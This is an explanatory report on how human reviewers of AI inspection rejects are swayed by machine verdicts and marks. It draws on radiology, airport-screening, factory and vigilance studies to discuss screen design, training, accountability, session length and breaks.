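Reviewers can have practical reasons to follow the machine against their own judgement. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's positive findings even if they doubted them, because of possible legal consequences. A factory reviewer may likewise confirm a reject they doubt, since customers complain about released defects but nobody notices when a good part is scrapped.

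Changing one's mind after seeing a machine's output isn't always bias. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) records why trainee radiologists revised their readings of mammograms. When they changed the rating itself, some said the AI had flagged something they had missed, and about as many said they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Agreeing out of trust adds confidence without another look at the image, so a reviewer's certainty is a poor guide to whether anyone has checked the part.

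### Defects that the machine leaves unmarked

A wrong mark gives reviewers something to examine. When a defect has no mark, they have to search for it, and the missing mark may discourage them from searching. In an early mammography test by Alberdi and colleagues in 2004, experienced readers examined 60 mammograms, half of them with cancer. According to Bertović's summary, the detection software had marked ten of the cancers correctly, put its mark in the wrong place for 11 and left nine unmarked. Readers with the software found significantly fewer of the wrongly marked and unmarked cancers than readers without it. In a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, participants who weren't pilots detected 59% of events with an automated aid and 97% without one.

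The cancers with misplaced marks resemble the miscues, or misplaced alarms, in the airport experiment. But Huegli and colleagues gave every group an aid, so we can't tell from their result whether screeners would have found more knives without one. The aneurysm study also provides little evidence on omission errors, because the ten scans chosen for their real aneurysms contained no AI errors.

Some airport systems now highlight guns and knives as well as explosives. In a 2025 experiment, CASRA tracked screeners' eyes to learn whether such a system does harm when it misses a threat, and whether screeners focus less when they use it. CASRA has not announced any results. Eye tracking could distinguish screeners who never looked at an unmarked knife from those who looked at it but didn't recognise it. The first group would need a better search routine, while the second would need more practice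 recognising knives.

There is less evidence on unmarked defects than on false marks, and it is older. Test sets also have a far higher rate of disease than clinical practice, and reading images in a test differs from reading them in daily work. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) notes that direct evidence from breast-imaging practice is still limited. In a factory, the risk of missing unmarked defects mainly affects people who audit accepted parts, and they could work without seeing the model's output.

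### Experience, warnings and past failures

Experience generally protects people against false marks, but studies disagree about how much. False marks did not make the neuroradiologists in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study more suspicious of an aneurysm, while wrong BI-RADS suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists more often than not. The tasks may explain some of the difference. An expert can recognise a harmless loop in a vessel, but choosing between neighbouring points on a scale leaves more room for a suggestion to influence the decision. The aneurysm study also had only three readers at each experience level, too few to show that experts are immune.

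Experience may protect reviewers less when the machine fails to flag a problem. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. A factory therefore has some reason to assign its most experienced inspectors to doubtful rejects, but no grounds to assume they will notice defects the model missed.

Telling people that a machine can fail seems to do little by itself. Bertović told half of her trainees that the software's results were "almost always correct" and the other half that they were not always correct. Afterwards, both groups rated the software similarly. She therefore did not compare how many errors each group had accepted, so her result does not show whether the instructions affected behaviour. The errors that all the trainees met early on may also have outweighed the instructions. Still,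 the students in the control-room simulation had been explicitly warned, and 43% of those with an aid followed its wrong advice. In chest radiography, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

Seeing the machine fail had a clearer effect. In the second control-room experiment, the aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start and all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. Whether students received five or 20 correct diagnoses before the final one made no significant difference. Among the students who worked longest, those who had seen an early failure checked 97% of the necessary readings,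 compared with 92% for the others, and kept checking as their trust recovered. By contrast, the drivers in the previous section watched their car more closely only while it was failing.

The longest of these sessions included about two hours of work after the first failure, so the students' caution might not last for months on a production line. Their caution may also depend on the kind of error. A reviewer who clears false rejects all day knows that the model raises false alarms, but may never have seen it draw a box around a speck of dust beside a real defect.

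## Designing the review screen and preparing the reviewer

What reviewers see on the screen and what they practise both affect how they respond to a wrong verdict. The screen might show the model's score, mark the suspected defect, put a good part beside the rejected one, or hide the verdict until the reviewer has judged the part. The best evidence on these choices comes from a Siemens factory, where experienced workers did worse than the model when they saw only its score, and slightly better when they also saw the areas it had marked as unusual.

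### A score with and without a heatmap

In the summer of 2021, Julian Senoner and colleagues asked workers at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland, to inspect photographs of printed circuit boards. They published the results in 2024 in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. The final sample was 48 workers, who averaged nearly 14 years' experience. Each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 boards, 28 of them defective because a component was missing, wrong or faulty.

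All the workers saw a reference picture of a faultless board and a quality score from 0 to 100. They knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could make mistakes, but not how often. A randomly chosen group of 26 also saw a *heatmap*, a colour overlay that is brightest where a board differs most from faultless ones. The other 22 saw no heatmap.

| | Model alone | Workers with score | Workers with score and heatmap |
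|---|---|---|---|
| Defects detected | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards missed, out of 28 | 2 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Good boards rejected, out of 172 | 3 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| Correct verdicts followed | – | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong verdicts overruled | – | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Decision time per board | – | 5.0 s | 4.9 s |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards rejected and the share of good boards accepted. The workers' board counts are averages per person, calculated from the published rates.

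Workers with only the score made about 13 errors each, while the model made five. On average, they overruled about 12.7 correct verdicts and accepted fewer than one wrong verdict. On these boards, the factory would have done better to apply the model's cut-off without review. Workers with heatmaps made about three errors each. They detected no more defects than the model alone, but they overturned most of its false rejects.

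The figures for overruling wrong verdicts come from only five of the 200 boards. The model's detection rate of 92.9% means that it caught 26 of the 28 defective boards and missed two. Its balanced accuracy of 95.6% implies that it accepted 98.3% of the good boards (2 × 95.6% − 92.9%), or 169 of 172, and falsely rejected three. Workers with the score alone overruled the model in 95 of 110 decisions about these five boards, and workers with heatmaps did so in 126 of 130. Senoner and colleagues found the difference statistically significant, but five other mistakes by the model might have given a different result. The figures for correct verdicts are firmer because they cover 195 boards.

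The published rates also allow an estimate of *c*, the share of true rejects that a reviewer confirms. Workers with only the score caught about 23 defective boards each, including 1.3 to 2 that the model had missed. So they confirmed about 21 of the model's 26 true rejects, which gives a *c* of 81% to 83%. For workers with heatmaps, *c* was 92% to 93%. On the invented line, review broke even at a *c* of just over 93% when an escape cost €50, so even the heatmap group would have fallen slightly short of breaking even. The Siemens workers also had an easier job in one respect, because 90% of the model's rejects were correct, compared with 32% on the invented line.

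The experiment has some weaknesses. The analysis excluded six workers who ran out of time, five of them from the group without heatmaps. Heatmaps still raised balanced accuracy by about eight points when Senoner and colleagues included all the excluded workers. The decision times in the table are averages of each worker's median, so they may hide slow decisions on difficult boards. Siemens also funded one of the researchers, so an independent replication would be valuable.

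No factory worker inspected the boards without the model's output, so it is unclear whether the score helped them. A repeat with 430 online participants, none trained in inspection, included a group without the model's output. Participants detected 54% of defects with only the reference picture, 66% when they also had the score, and 78% when they had both the score and the heatmap. The score therefore helped untrained people, although all three groups did worse than the model alone.

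### Radiologists agreed more, even when the model was wrong

Senoner and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2024 with 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lesion. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, while the model alone reached 82.2%. Decision time again did not differ significantly. Both groups found 90.4% of the images with lesions, so the improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms.

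The heatmaps did not help the radiologists notice the model's mistakes. Those who saw them overruled 50.8% of the model's wrong verdicts, compared with 57.7% for those who saw only the score. Here too the model was wrong on just five images, and the paper reports no significance test, so the difference may be due to chance.

| Change in agreement with the model when people also saw a heatmap | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
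|---|---|---|
| Siemens workers | +5.1 points | −10.5 points |
| Radiologists | +9.7 points | +6.9 points |

An explanation helps reviewers check the AI's verdicts when it makes them agree more with correct verdicts and less with wrong ones, as it did at Siemens. If agreement rises for both, the explanation is mainly persuasive. Persuasion can still improve the average result when the model is usually right, as happened with the radiologists. But on the invented line, 68% of the rejects are wrong. If heatmaps changed the reviewer's agreement there as they changed the radiologists', they would lower the reviewer's accuracy by one to two points.

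Differences between the two tasks may explain the difference in results. A worker who sees a bright patch on a circuit board can check that spot against the reference picture to see whether a component is missing. A radiologist has no picture of the same patient without a lesion, and a faint shadow can remain ambiguous after a second look. The heatmaps also differed, since the one for circuit boards showed where a board departed from faultless examples, while the one for X-rays showed which areas had influenced the model's prediction. The experiments did not test these explanations separately.

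### When the mark is in the wrong place

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) tested highlights in a simulated chocolate factory. Participants had five seconds to find a faulty bar in a mould of 81. A message first showed whether the AI had classified the mould as faulty. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its mistakes. The results below are from the second experiment, in which 30 people looked for small fractures.

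| Situation | Errors without box | Errors with box | Time without box | Time with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty mould, box on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% | 3.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Faulty mould, box in the wrong place | 29.3% | 54.1% | 3.1 s | 2.9 s |
| Good mould, wrongly flagged | 9.5% | 6.7% | 4.1 s | 3.1 s |
| Faulty mould that the AI passed, so no box | 43.1% | 50.9% | 3.2 s | 3.0 s |

A correctly placed box almost eliminated errors, while a misplaced one nearly doubled them. The last two rows show no statistically significant change in errors.

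Eye tracking helps explain the effect of the misplaced boxes. When a box was misplaced, participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould instead of 2.6, and they looked at the real fault in 54% of trials instead of 75%. Many seem to have checked the box, seen intact chocolate and decided that the mould was fine. That conclusion is right for a false reject but wrong when the fault is elsewhere, and a reviewer can distinguish the two cases only by searching the rest of the part. Müller and colleagues found that individuals differed widely, and only a few participants stopped searching almost completely.

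The mark showing a defect's location can be misplaced even when the verdict is right, because a method separate from the classifier often generates it. Müller and colleagues note that different methods can highlight very different areas for the same classifier. A factory should therefore test the marks as well as the verdicts, by running parts with known defects through the station and counting how often the mark covers the defect.

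The Siemens result looks unusually good compared with the wider research. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, a family of highlights that includes heatmaps. Some studies found benefits, but even more found no effect, and it was not uncommon for the maps to worsen performance. The maps led people to assume that the AI was right and to agree with it even when it was wrong or uncertain. Benefits were also less common in tasks that focused on the image than in tasks that focused on the AI, and inspection focuses on the image.

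### Judging before seeing the verdict

If seeing the AI's verdict biases reviewers, a factory could ask for their own judgement first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accept advice. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in three-quarters of the meals.

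In one design, participants made their own choice and could change it after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In a third, they waited 30 seconds for it. The comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

| Identifying the ingredient | No AI | AI shown immediately | Own choice first, on request or after a wait |
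|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three designs reduced over-reliance but did not improve overall accuracy. These figures imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67%, so participants probably also rejected more good advice. This would be a serious drawback in reject review, where overriding a correct reject decision means releasing a defect. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more from the designs than others did. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a delay.

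These designs can add a lot of review time. On the invented line, a 30-second wait for each of the 293 rejects would add almost two and a half hours to a shift. An independent judgement that takes five extra seconds per reject would add 24 minutes.

Even when asked to judge first, a reviewer who receives only rejects already knows the model's verdict, a problem the meal experiment did not have. The screen can hide only the score, the type of defect and the mark. To hide the verdict too, the factory would have to mix accepted parts into the review. If it added one for every reject, the reviewer would have 49 seconds per part instead of 98, and the share of defective parts would fall from 32% to about 16%. With defects rarer, the reviewer might be even more inclined to release defective parts. For most stations, hiding the mark is more practical, since it at least gives the reviewer a reason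 to search the whole part.

### Reference parts and confidence scores

A reference part is cheap and gives the reviewer something to check a mark against. Its separate effect is unknown because both groups of Siemens workers had a reference picture. The untrained online participants who had only this picture still missed almost half the defects, so a reference can't replace a good search.

The reference should show the same view as the image of the rejected part, ideally enlarged around the mark, so that the reviewer doesn't have to search for the matching spot. A reference works best for uniform products such as circuit boards and printed logos. For Klein's roofing shingles, whose surfaces all differ, a factory would need several good examples and a few borderline ones.

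Confidence scores have less support. In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between a comparison design in which the AI stated its confidence whenever it was uncertain and one that showed only an explanation. The Siemens quality score was also a graded signal, and workers who relied on it alone overruled many correct verdicts. In medicine, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that explanations and displays of uncertainty had both positive and negative effects.

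A confidence score is quick to read, but it doesn't show the reviewer where to look. It can also mislead if the model is uncalibrated. Factories will often get more from using the score to decide which parts need review, with the cut-offs described earlier, than from displaying it.

### Practising on the machine's failures

Reviewers need practice with the machine's mistakes, because warnings alone have little effect. Students in the control-room simulation by Manzey and colleagues were more careful after they had seen the aid fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had already tested this as training in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). Students who met wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid more thoroughly than students who had only been told it could fail, although the training did not eliminate complacency.

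The choice of failures matters. A reviewer on the invented line sees 198 false rejects every shift, and more of them in training would mainly teach that the model is usually wrong. That could increase disuse, which was the larger problem at Siemens. The practice set should concentrate on cases that reviewers seldom meet or seldom recognise:

- real defects that look harmless at first glance
- a mark on a speck of dust, with a real defect elsewhere on the part
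- a part with two defects, only one of them marked
- a few ordinary false rejects, so that "defective" isn't always the right answer

Reviewers should learn the correct answer right after each decision, while they still remember what they looked at. A set of 40 parts takes about 65 minutes at 98 seconds each, or less than four minutes at five seconds each. Nobody has shown how long the benefit lasts in a factory, so repeating a shorter set every few weeks is a reasonable precaution.

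### What to hold reviewers accountable for

Holding people accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias, but the effect depends on what they are accountable for. In a flight simulation with students, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (*Accountability and automation bias*, 2000) found that participants made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The result was weaker with professional pilots. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots they were accountable made no clear difference, but those who felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful to begin with, so the study doesn't show that a manager can create the same attitude.

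For reject review, accountability has to cover both kinds of error. If managers hear only about customer complaints, a reviewer's safest course is to confirm every reject. Counting only recovered parts gives the reviewer a reason to release too many. A fair measure combines *c* and *r*, weighted by the costs of an escape and a lost good part. This adds no time to the review, but someone has to establish the correct decision for a sample of the parts.

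### A screen for 98 seconds and a screen for five

With an average of 98 seconds per reject, the invented line has time for an independent judgement. One possible procedure is:

1. The reviewer picks up the part, compares it with a good one and records "good" or "defective" before the screen marks anything. This takes about 20 seconds.
2. The screen shows the mark, and the reviewer examines that spot under a lamp for about ten seconds.
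3. If the part still seems good, the reviewer searches the rest of it for another 30 seconds before releasing it.

The reviewer does the extra search only on parts that are about to go back to the line, because only they can become escapes. If the reviewer first judges 80% of the false rejects and 10% of the true ones to be good, 168 parts need this step. The whole procedure then takes just under four hours per shift, or 47 seconds per reject, which leaves spare time for bursts of rejects.

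If the extra search and the mark halve the number of true rejects that the reviewer releases, *c* rises from 90% to 95%. With a false reject costing €2 and an escape costing €50, the review then gains about €79 per shift before wages, instead of losing €158. That gain would not pay for four hours of work. If both costs were ten times higher, the gain would be about €790, and the procedure might be worthwhile.

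A reviewer with five seconds has no time for any of this, including judging first or interpreting a confidence score. The screen should show an enlarged view of the marked area next to the same area of a good part, with one question: is this spot clearly harmless? If the reviewer says no or isn't sure, the reject stands or the part goes to another test. The Siemens workers took about five seconds over a typical board and had an average of ten available, yet some still ran out of time.

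The reviewer will rarely look beyond the mark, so whether the review is worthwhile depends largely on the mark's accuracy. The table applies the error rates from the chocolate experiment to 100 rejects, 32 of them correct, the same share as on the invented line.

| Mark | Good parts recovered | Defects released | Good parts recovered per defect released |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 10.4 | 6 |
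| Covers the defect 80% of the time | 63 | 4.0 | 16 |
| Covers the defect 95% of the time | 63 | 1.5 | 43 |

An escape that costs €50 is as expensive as 25 false rejects. At those prices, review saves money, before wages, only with the most accurate of the three marks. It breaks even when the mark covers the defect about 89% of the time. Real reviewers may do worse than these figures, because 85% of the flagged moulds in the experiment were faulty and participants had little reason to expect false alarms. A factory should measure the accuracy of the marks separately for each type of defect, and accept the AI's rejects without review where that accuracy is too low.

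## Setting shift length, pace and breaks

A reviewer may miss more defects late in a shift than at the start, even with a well-designed screen. There are four possible causes, though tiredness is the usual explanation. The first is the vigilance decrement, a drop in detection that develops within minutes on a monitoring task. The second is fatigue, which builds up over a long day, at night or after poor sleep. The third is that defects are rare, which makes them easy to miss at any hour because people who seldom find one stop expecting it. The fourth is time pressure, which keeps reviewers from looking for long enough. A break may help with the vigilance decrement but do nothing about the rarity of defects, so a factory needs to know which cause is behind its missed defects.

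### Sensitivity and criterion

*Signal detection theory* separates two reasons a reviewer can miss a defect. It assumes that each rejected part gives the reviewer an impression of how defective it is. Defective parts look worse than good ones on average, but the two groups overlap because some reflections look like missing pigment. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the groups, or how well the reviewer can tell them apart. The *criterion* is how defective a part must look before the reviewer calls it defective, and it works like the model's threshold.

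Both can be calculated from *c*, the share of true rejects that the reviewer confirms, and *r*, the share of false rejects that they release:

*d*′ = *z*(*c*) − *z*(1 − *r*)

*k* = −½ × [*z*(*c*) + *z*(1 − *r*)]

*d*′ is sensitivity, calculated as for the airport machines, and *k* is the criterion. A higher *k* is stricter, meaning the reviewer needs more evidence to call a part defective. The first row below describes the original reviewer on the invented line. The other rows show two ways *c* could later fall to 80%, as if each lasted a whole shift.

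| Reviewer | True rejects confirmed | False rejects confirmed | *d*′ | *k* | Defects released | Good parts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 | 9.5 | 40 |
| With a stricter criterion | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | +0.22 | 19 | 20 |
| With lower sensitivity | 80% | 34% | 1.24 | −0.22 | 19 | 68 |

The number of released defects doubles in both cases, so counting misses isn't enough to distinguish them. The second reviewer sees defects as well as before but has become reluctant to report them, and may need feedback or a reminder of the consequences of releasing one. The third may need rest, better light or more time.

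The criterion also affects whether review pays at all. If the impressions follow normal curves of equal width, the cheapest criterion is

*k* = ln[(false rejects ÷ true rejects) × (cost of a false reject ÷ cost of an escape)] ÷ *d*′.

With 198 false rejects, 95 true ones, and costs of €2 for confirming a false reject and €50 for releasing a true one, this gives a criterion of −1.17. A reviewer with that criterion and the same *d*′ of 2.12 would confirm 98.7% of the true rejects and release only 46% of the false ones. Review would then gain about €120 a shift before wages, instead of losing €158. The reviewer should therefore release a part only when almost sure that it is good, and a drift towards releasing parts more readily is expensive.

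The four causes tend to leave different traces:

| Cause | When misses rise | Likely sign in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | With minutes since the last break | Stricter criterion, sometimes lower sensitivity |
| Fatigue | Late in a long day, at night, after lost sleep | Slow responses and lapses |
| Rarity | From the first minute | Stricter criterion and shorter searches |
| Time pressure | Whenever the queue is long | Short viewing times, probably lower sensitivity |

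These signs overlap because a person responds to nothing during a lapse, so hits and false alarms both fall. This can look like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. A separate reaction-time test can help identify fatigue. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, tests as short as three minutes detect the loss of about four hours' sleep.

### What happens in laboratory watches

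During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more submarines the longer they watched, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move in steps for two hours and had to report occasional double steps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the National Academies Press, detection fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. In many later experiments, at least half of the total drop occurred in the first 15 minutes.

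Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about whether people lose sensitivity or become stricter. Raja Parasuraman concluded in 1979 that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard. See, Howe and colleagues (1995) combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that the loss was more widespread. They divided the drop in sensitivity between the first and last periods of a watch by a measure of its random variation. The average was 0.73 and the median 0.55, but results varied widely. When people had to compare physical features such as brightness with a remembered standard, the predicted loss rose from almost nothing at the slowest event rates to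 about 1 at the fastest.

Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that part of this loss is an artefact. Observers in many experiments raise hardly any false alarms. When their criterion becomes stricter, hits fall but false alarms can't go below zero, so the calculated sensitivity falls. In the 2016 experiment, people looked for the names of four-legged animals, and some of the other words named animals without four legs. When Thomson and colleagues compared the targets with only these similar words, the criterion changed but sensitivity didn't.

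Other researchers have disputed that argument, and a 2021 analysis by McCarley and Yamani found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. Skinner, Cook and colleagues again attribute the decline to the criterion in a 2026 conference poster, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*. A stricter criterion is the more consistent finding, so a factory should check for it first. The measurement problem is smaller for a reviewer who wrongly confirms one false reject in five than for an auditor who almost never raises a false alarm.

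### Rare defects are easy to miss at any hour

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested how often people miss a target that seldom appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the miss rate in their study rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. This rise in misses is called the *low-prevalence effect*, or rare-target effect. It differs from the classic vigilance decrement because the images stay on screen until the searcher moves on, whereas the double step in Mackworth's clock test lasted only a moment.

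Trained people also show the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and US airport security officers, and describes it as hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven countermeasures, including slower responses and two people searching together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one increased detection of rare targets: short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also increased false alarms. Planting defects in normal work is a similar approach.

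The effect of rare targets can also grow during a session. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and reported when one was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%. Sensitivity did not change over the session, but people became less willing to report a larger disc, especially when targets were rare. One explanation is probability matching, in which people begin by expecting too many targets and gradually adjust to the true rate. Probability matching may also affect how airport screeners answer alarms.

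### Professionals at work

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, followed by a ten-minute break or a different task. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested longer sessions at an international airport for four months. Twenty-two screeners worked for up to 60 minutes and could stop earlier if they felt tired, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. Together they inspected 436,512 images in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. The airport measured detection with fake threat images.

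Both groups found about 86% of the fake threats. In the group with longer sessions, detection fell over time when the workload was high, as it was for about 15% of the images, but did not fall significantly when the workload was low or average. Screeners also became slightly faster and sent fewer bags for a search as a session went on. Buser and colleagues think the screeners were saving effort, but without a true false-alarm rate they could not separate sensitivity from criterion.

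An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez (2016) found the same combined effect of time and workload in sessions of up to 30 minutes. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. Detection stayed stable at slower rates.

The largest study, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), analysed decisions by 360 experts on the mammograms of 1,069,566 women. It counted how many cases each expert had read since their last pause of at least 20 minutes.

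| Cases since the last break | Women recalled for more tests | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% | 73.7 s |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 s |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 s |

The share of cancers that the experts found did not change measurably over 200 cases, which took most of them more than two hours. They recalled fewer healthy women as they went on, so their overall accuracy improved. Their signal-detection sensitivity, or ability to tell cancers from healthy cases, stayed about the same, while their criterion for recall became stricter. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the stricter criterion did little harm because the experts had started by recalling women with only minimal signs of disease.

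One part of the trial tested whether easier cases came later by having two experts read each batch in opposite orders. Both became faster and recalled fewer women as they went on. The study still can't show how the experts would have performed if they couldn't choose their own pace and breaks.

In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, radiologists found 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women over the first 100 cases, a relative fall of 5%, and made ten fewer false recalls per 1,000. A reviewer of rejects whose criterion drifted in the same way would recover more good parts but release more defects, and at €50 per escaped defect, even a small rise matters.

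The fall in detection is therefore smaller in these field studies than in many laboratory experiments, and sometimes absent. One likely reason is that professionals can look at an image for longer when unsure. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. Professionals also often choose when to rest, and a real cancer or weapon matters more to them than a jump on a clock. However, field researchers rarely know about every missed target, so they may overlook small declines in detection.

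Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in Medline, a medical database, but only four tested it in real work. Two concerned radar, one baggage screening and one breast screening. One radar study found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes, and the other found none. None of the four was done in a factory, though the count is incomplete because it omits Meuter and Lacherez's airport data. The other research described here didn't follow factory reviewers of AI rejects through whole shifts either. A factory will have to check its own records to learn how its reviewers' performance changes during the day.

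### The claim about 30 minutes

None of the studies described here supports, as a general rule, the claim by some vendors of inspection systems that human inspectors' accuracy falls below 70% after 30 minutes. Mackworth's observers lost about 10% in that time, and Meuter and Lacherez's busiest screeners still detected 87% of fake threats.

Accuracy below 70% is common in inspection and may be unrelated to time on task, so an inspector who is 67% accurate after half an hour may have been that accurate from the start. *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection* (Aust, Mitrovic and Pons, 2021) lists detection rates of 52% for highway bridges, 67% for piston rings and 76% for acoustic tiles.

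Such figures can also change as companies repeat them. 2M Technology's *5 statistics on x ray baggage screening* cites the study by Buser and colleagues for the claim that accuracy began to decline after 45 minutes. The study reports no such turning point and found no significant decline at low or average workloads. A buyer who sees such a figure should ask which study it comes from, what the task was and how high accuracy was at the start.

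### Reviewers and supervisors need different schedules

The reviewer on the invented line gets 293 rejects in eight hours, or about 0.6 a minute, and nearly one in three is defective. Each part stays in the reviewer's hand or on the screen until they decide. A classic vigilance decrement is unlikely under these conditions. Repetition is a more likely problem, because reviewers who have cleared many good parts may speed up and release others on weaker evidence. Bursts of rejects add time pressure.

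When a much lower share of rejects are true, as for a circuit-board operator with 95% false calls, the rare-target effect could matter too. On the fast line described earlier, the pace alone would be a concern. Its nine rejects a minute are well above the rate at which Meuter and Lacherez saw detection fall, although a bag and a printed logo take different amounts of time to judge.

A supervisor who watches accepted parts go by is in a much worse position. About 20 parts pass each minute, and the supervisor has to compare each one, seen only briefly, with a remembered good part. Only about one in 1,900 is an escape, and days may pass without a change in the inspection system itself, such as a smeared lens. The supervisor may also look away because the system is usually reliable.

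The factory should therefore not rely on continuous watching. Instead, the supervisor can audit accepted parts in short sessions, viewing a still image of each part beside one of a good part. The audit of 970 parts would take nine half-hour sessions, ideally shared between people.

Short sessions won't remove the rare-target effect. Even after detection falls to 70%, only about 0.3% of the accepted parts are defective, less than the 1% in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment. If auditors also missed 30% of the escapes, they would need to check about 1,390 parts instead of 970 for the same chance of finding one.

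### Breaks

The evidence that breaks help detection comes mainly from laboratory monitoring tasks. Mackworth found that a half-hour break helped, and a 1958 experiment found that 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection.

Breaks have improved detection less in image inspection. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* compared professional screeners who took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of a simulated hour with others who worked straight through. Performance did not fall in either group, but those who took breaks felt less distress. Chavaillaz and colleagues (2019) compared ten-minute, five-minute and self-chosen breaks in novices and found no difference in performance.

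A break can also change the criterion. The mammography experts recalled more women when they returned, especially after a long rest, and then gradually recalled fewer. In a factory, confirmed rejects might similarly rise after lunch. The factory would lose some good parts, but it could have fewer escapes.

Comfort and eye strain are reason enough to keep breaks, but these results suggest that an exact 20-minute limit has little support for reviewers who control their own pace. Buser and colleagues consider 30 to 40 minutes feasible for most screeners. The 15 participants in their survey reported that screening became difficult after 39 minutes on average, and their preferred session length was 32 minutes. A factory could start with sessions of about 30 minutes and lengthen them only if *c* and *r* stay steady.

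### Rotation

There is less evidence on rotation alone. The European rule accepts a change of task in place of a break. In the airport study, screeners in both groups either changed position or rested after a session, so the study can't show which is better. The effect of a telephone call in Mackworth's test suggests that a change of activity can help during a monotonous watch.

Reviewers should rotate to a different kind of task, such as fetching parts or reworking logos, because moving to another review screen gives their eyes no rest and leaves them making the same kind of decision. Rotation also spreads the work among people with different abilities. In Buser and colleagues' model, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time, workload, time of day and study date combined. A factory may therefore gain more by finding and helping a weak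 reviewer than by shortening everyone's sessions.

### Self-pacing

Two studies offer encouraging support for self-pacing, but neither compared it directly with machine-paced work. The mammography experts controlled their pace and breaks and kept finding cancers. The airport screeners who could end their own sessions reported more engagement than the control group, though the quieter room or the attention of being studied may also have contributed.

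People who set their own pace also tend to speed up. The average time per mammogram fell by a quarter over 200 cases. This did no measurable harm to experts who still had more than 50 seconds per case, but a reviewer who goes from five seconds to under four may stop searching beyond the mark. The station should record the time spent on each part, and the supervisor should review it alongside *c* and *r*. Paying reviewers by the number of parts they clear would undermine self-pacing because it rewards hurrying.

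### Queue limits

A queue limit caps how many rejects can wait for one reviewer. None of the studies tested such a limit, but both airport studies found that detection fell over time mainly under high workload. The gain may be modest, since Buser and colleagues expected little overall benefit from preventing high workload at their airport, where it was uncommon. Bursts may be worse in factories, because one worn printing pad can produce many rejects in a row.

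Suppose 60 rejects arrive in ten minutes and the reviewer takes 47 seconds over each, the average for the full procedure described earlier. About 47 parts are still waiting at the end of the burst. Clearing them takes another 37 minutes if no more arrive, so the holding bin needs room for them. Without that room, the reviewer would have to review a part every ten seconds to keep up.

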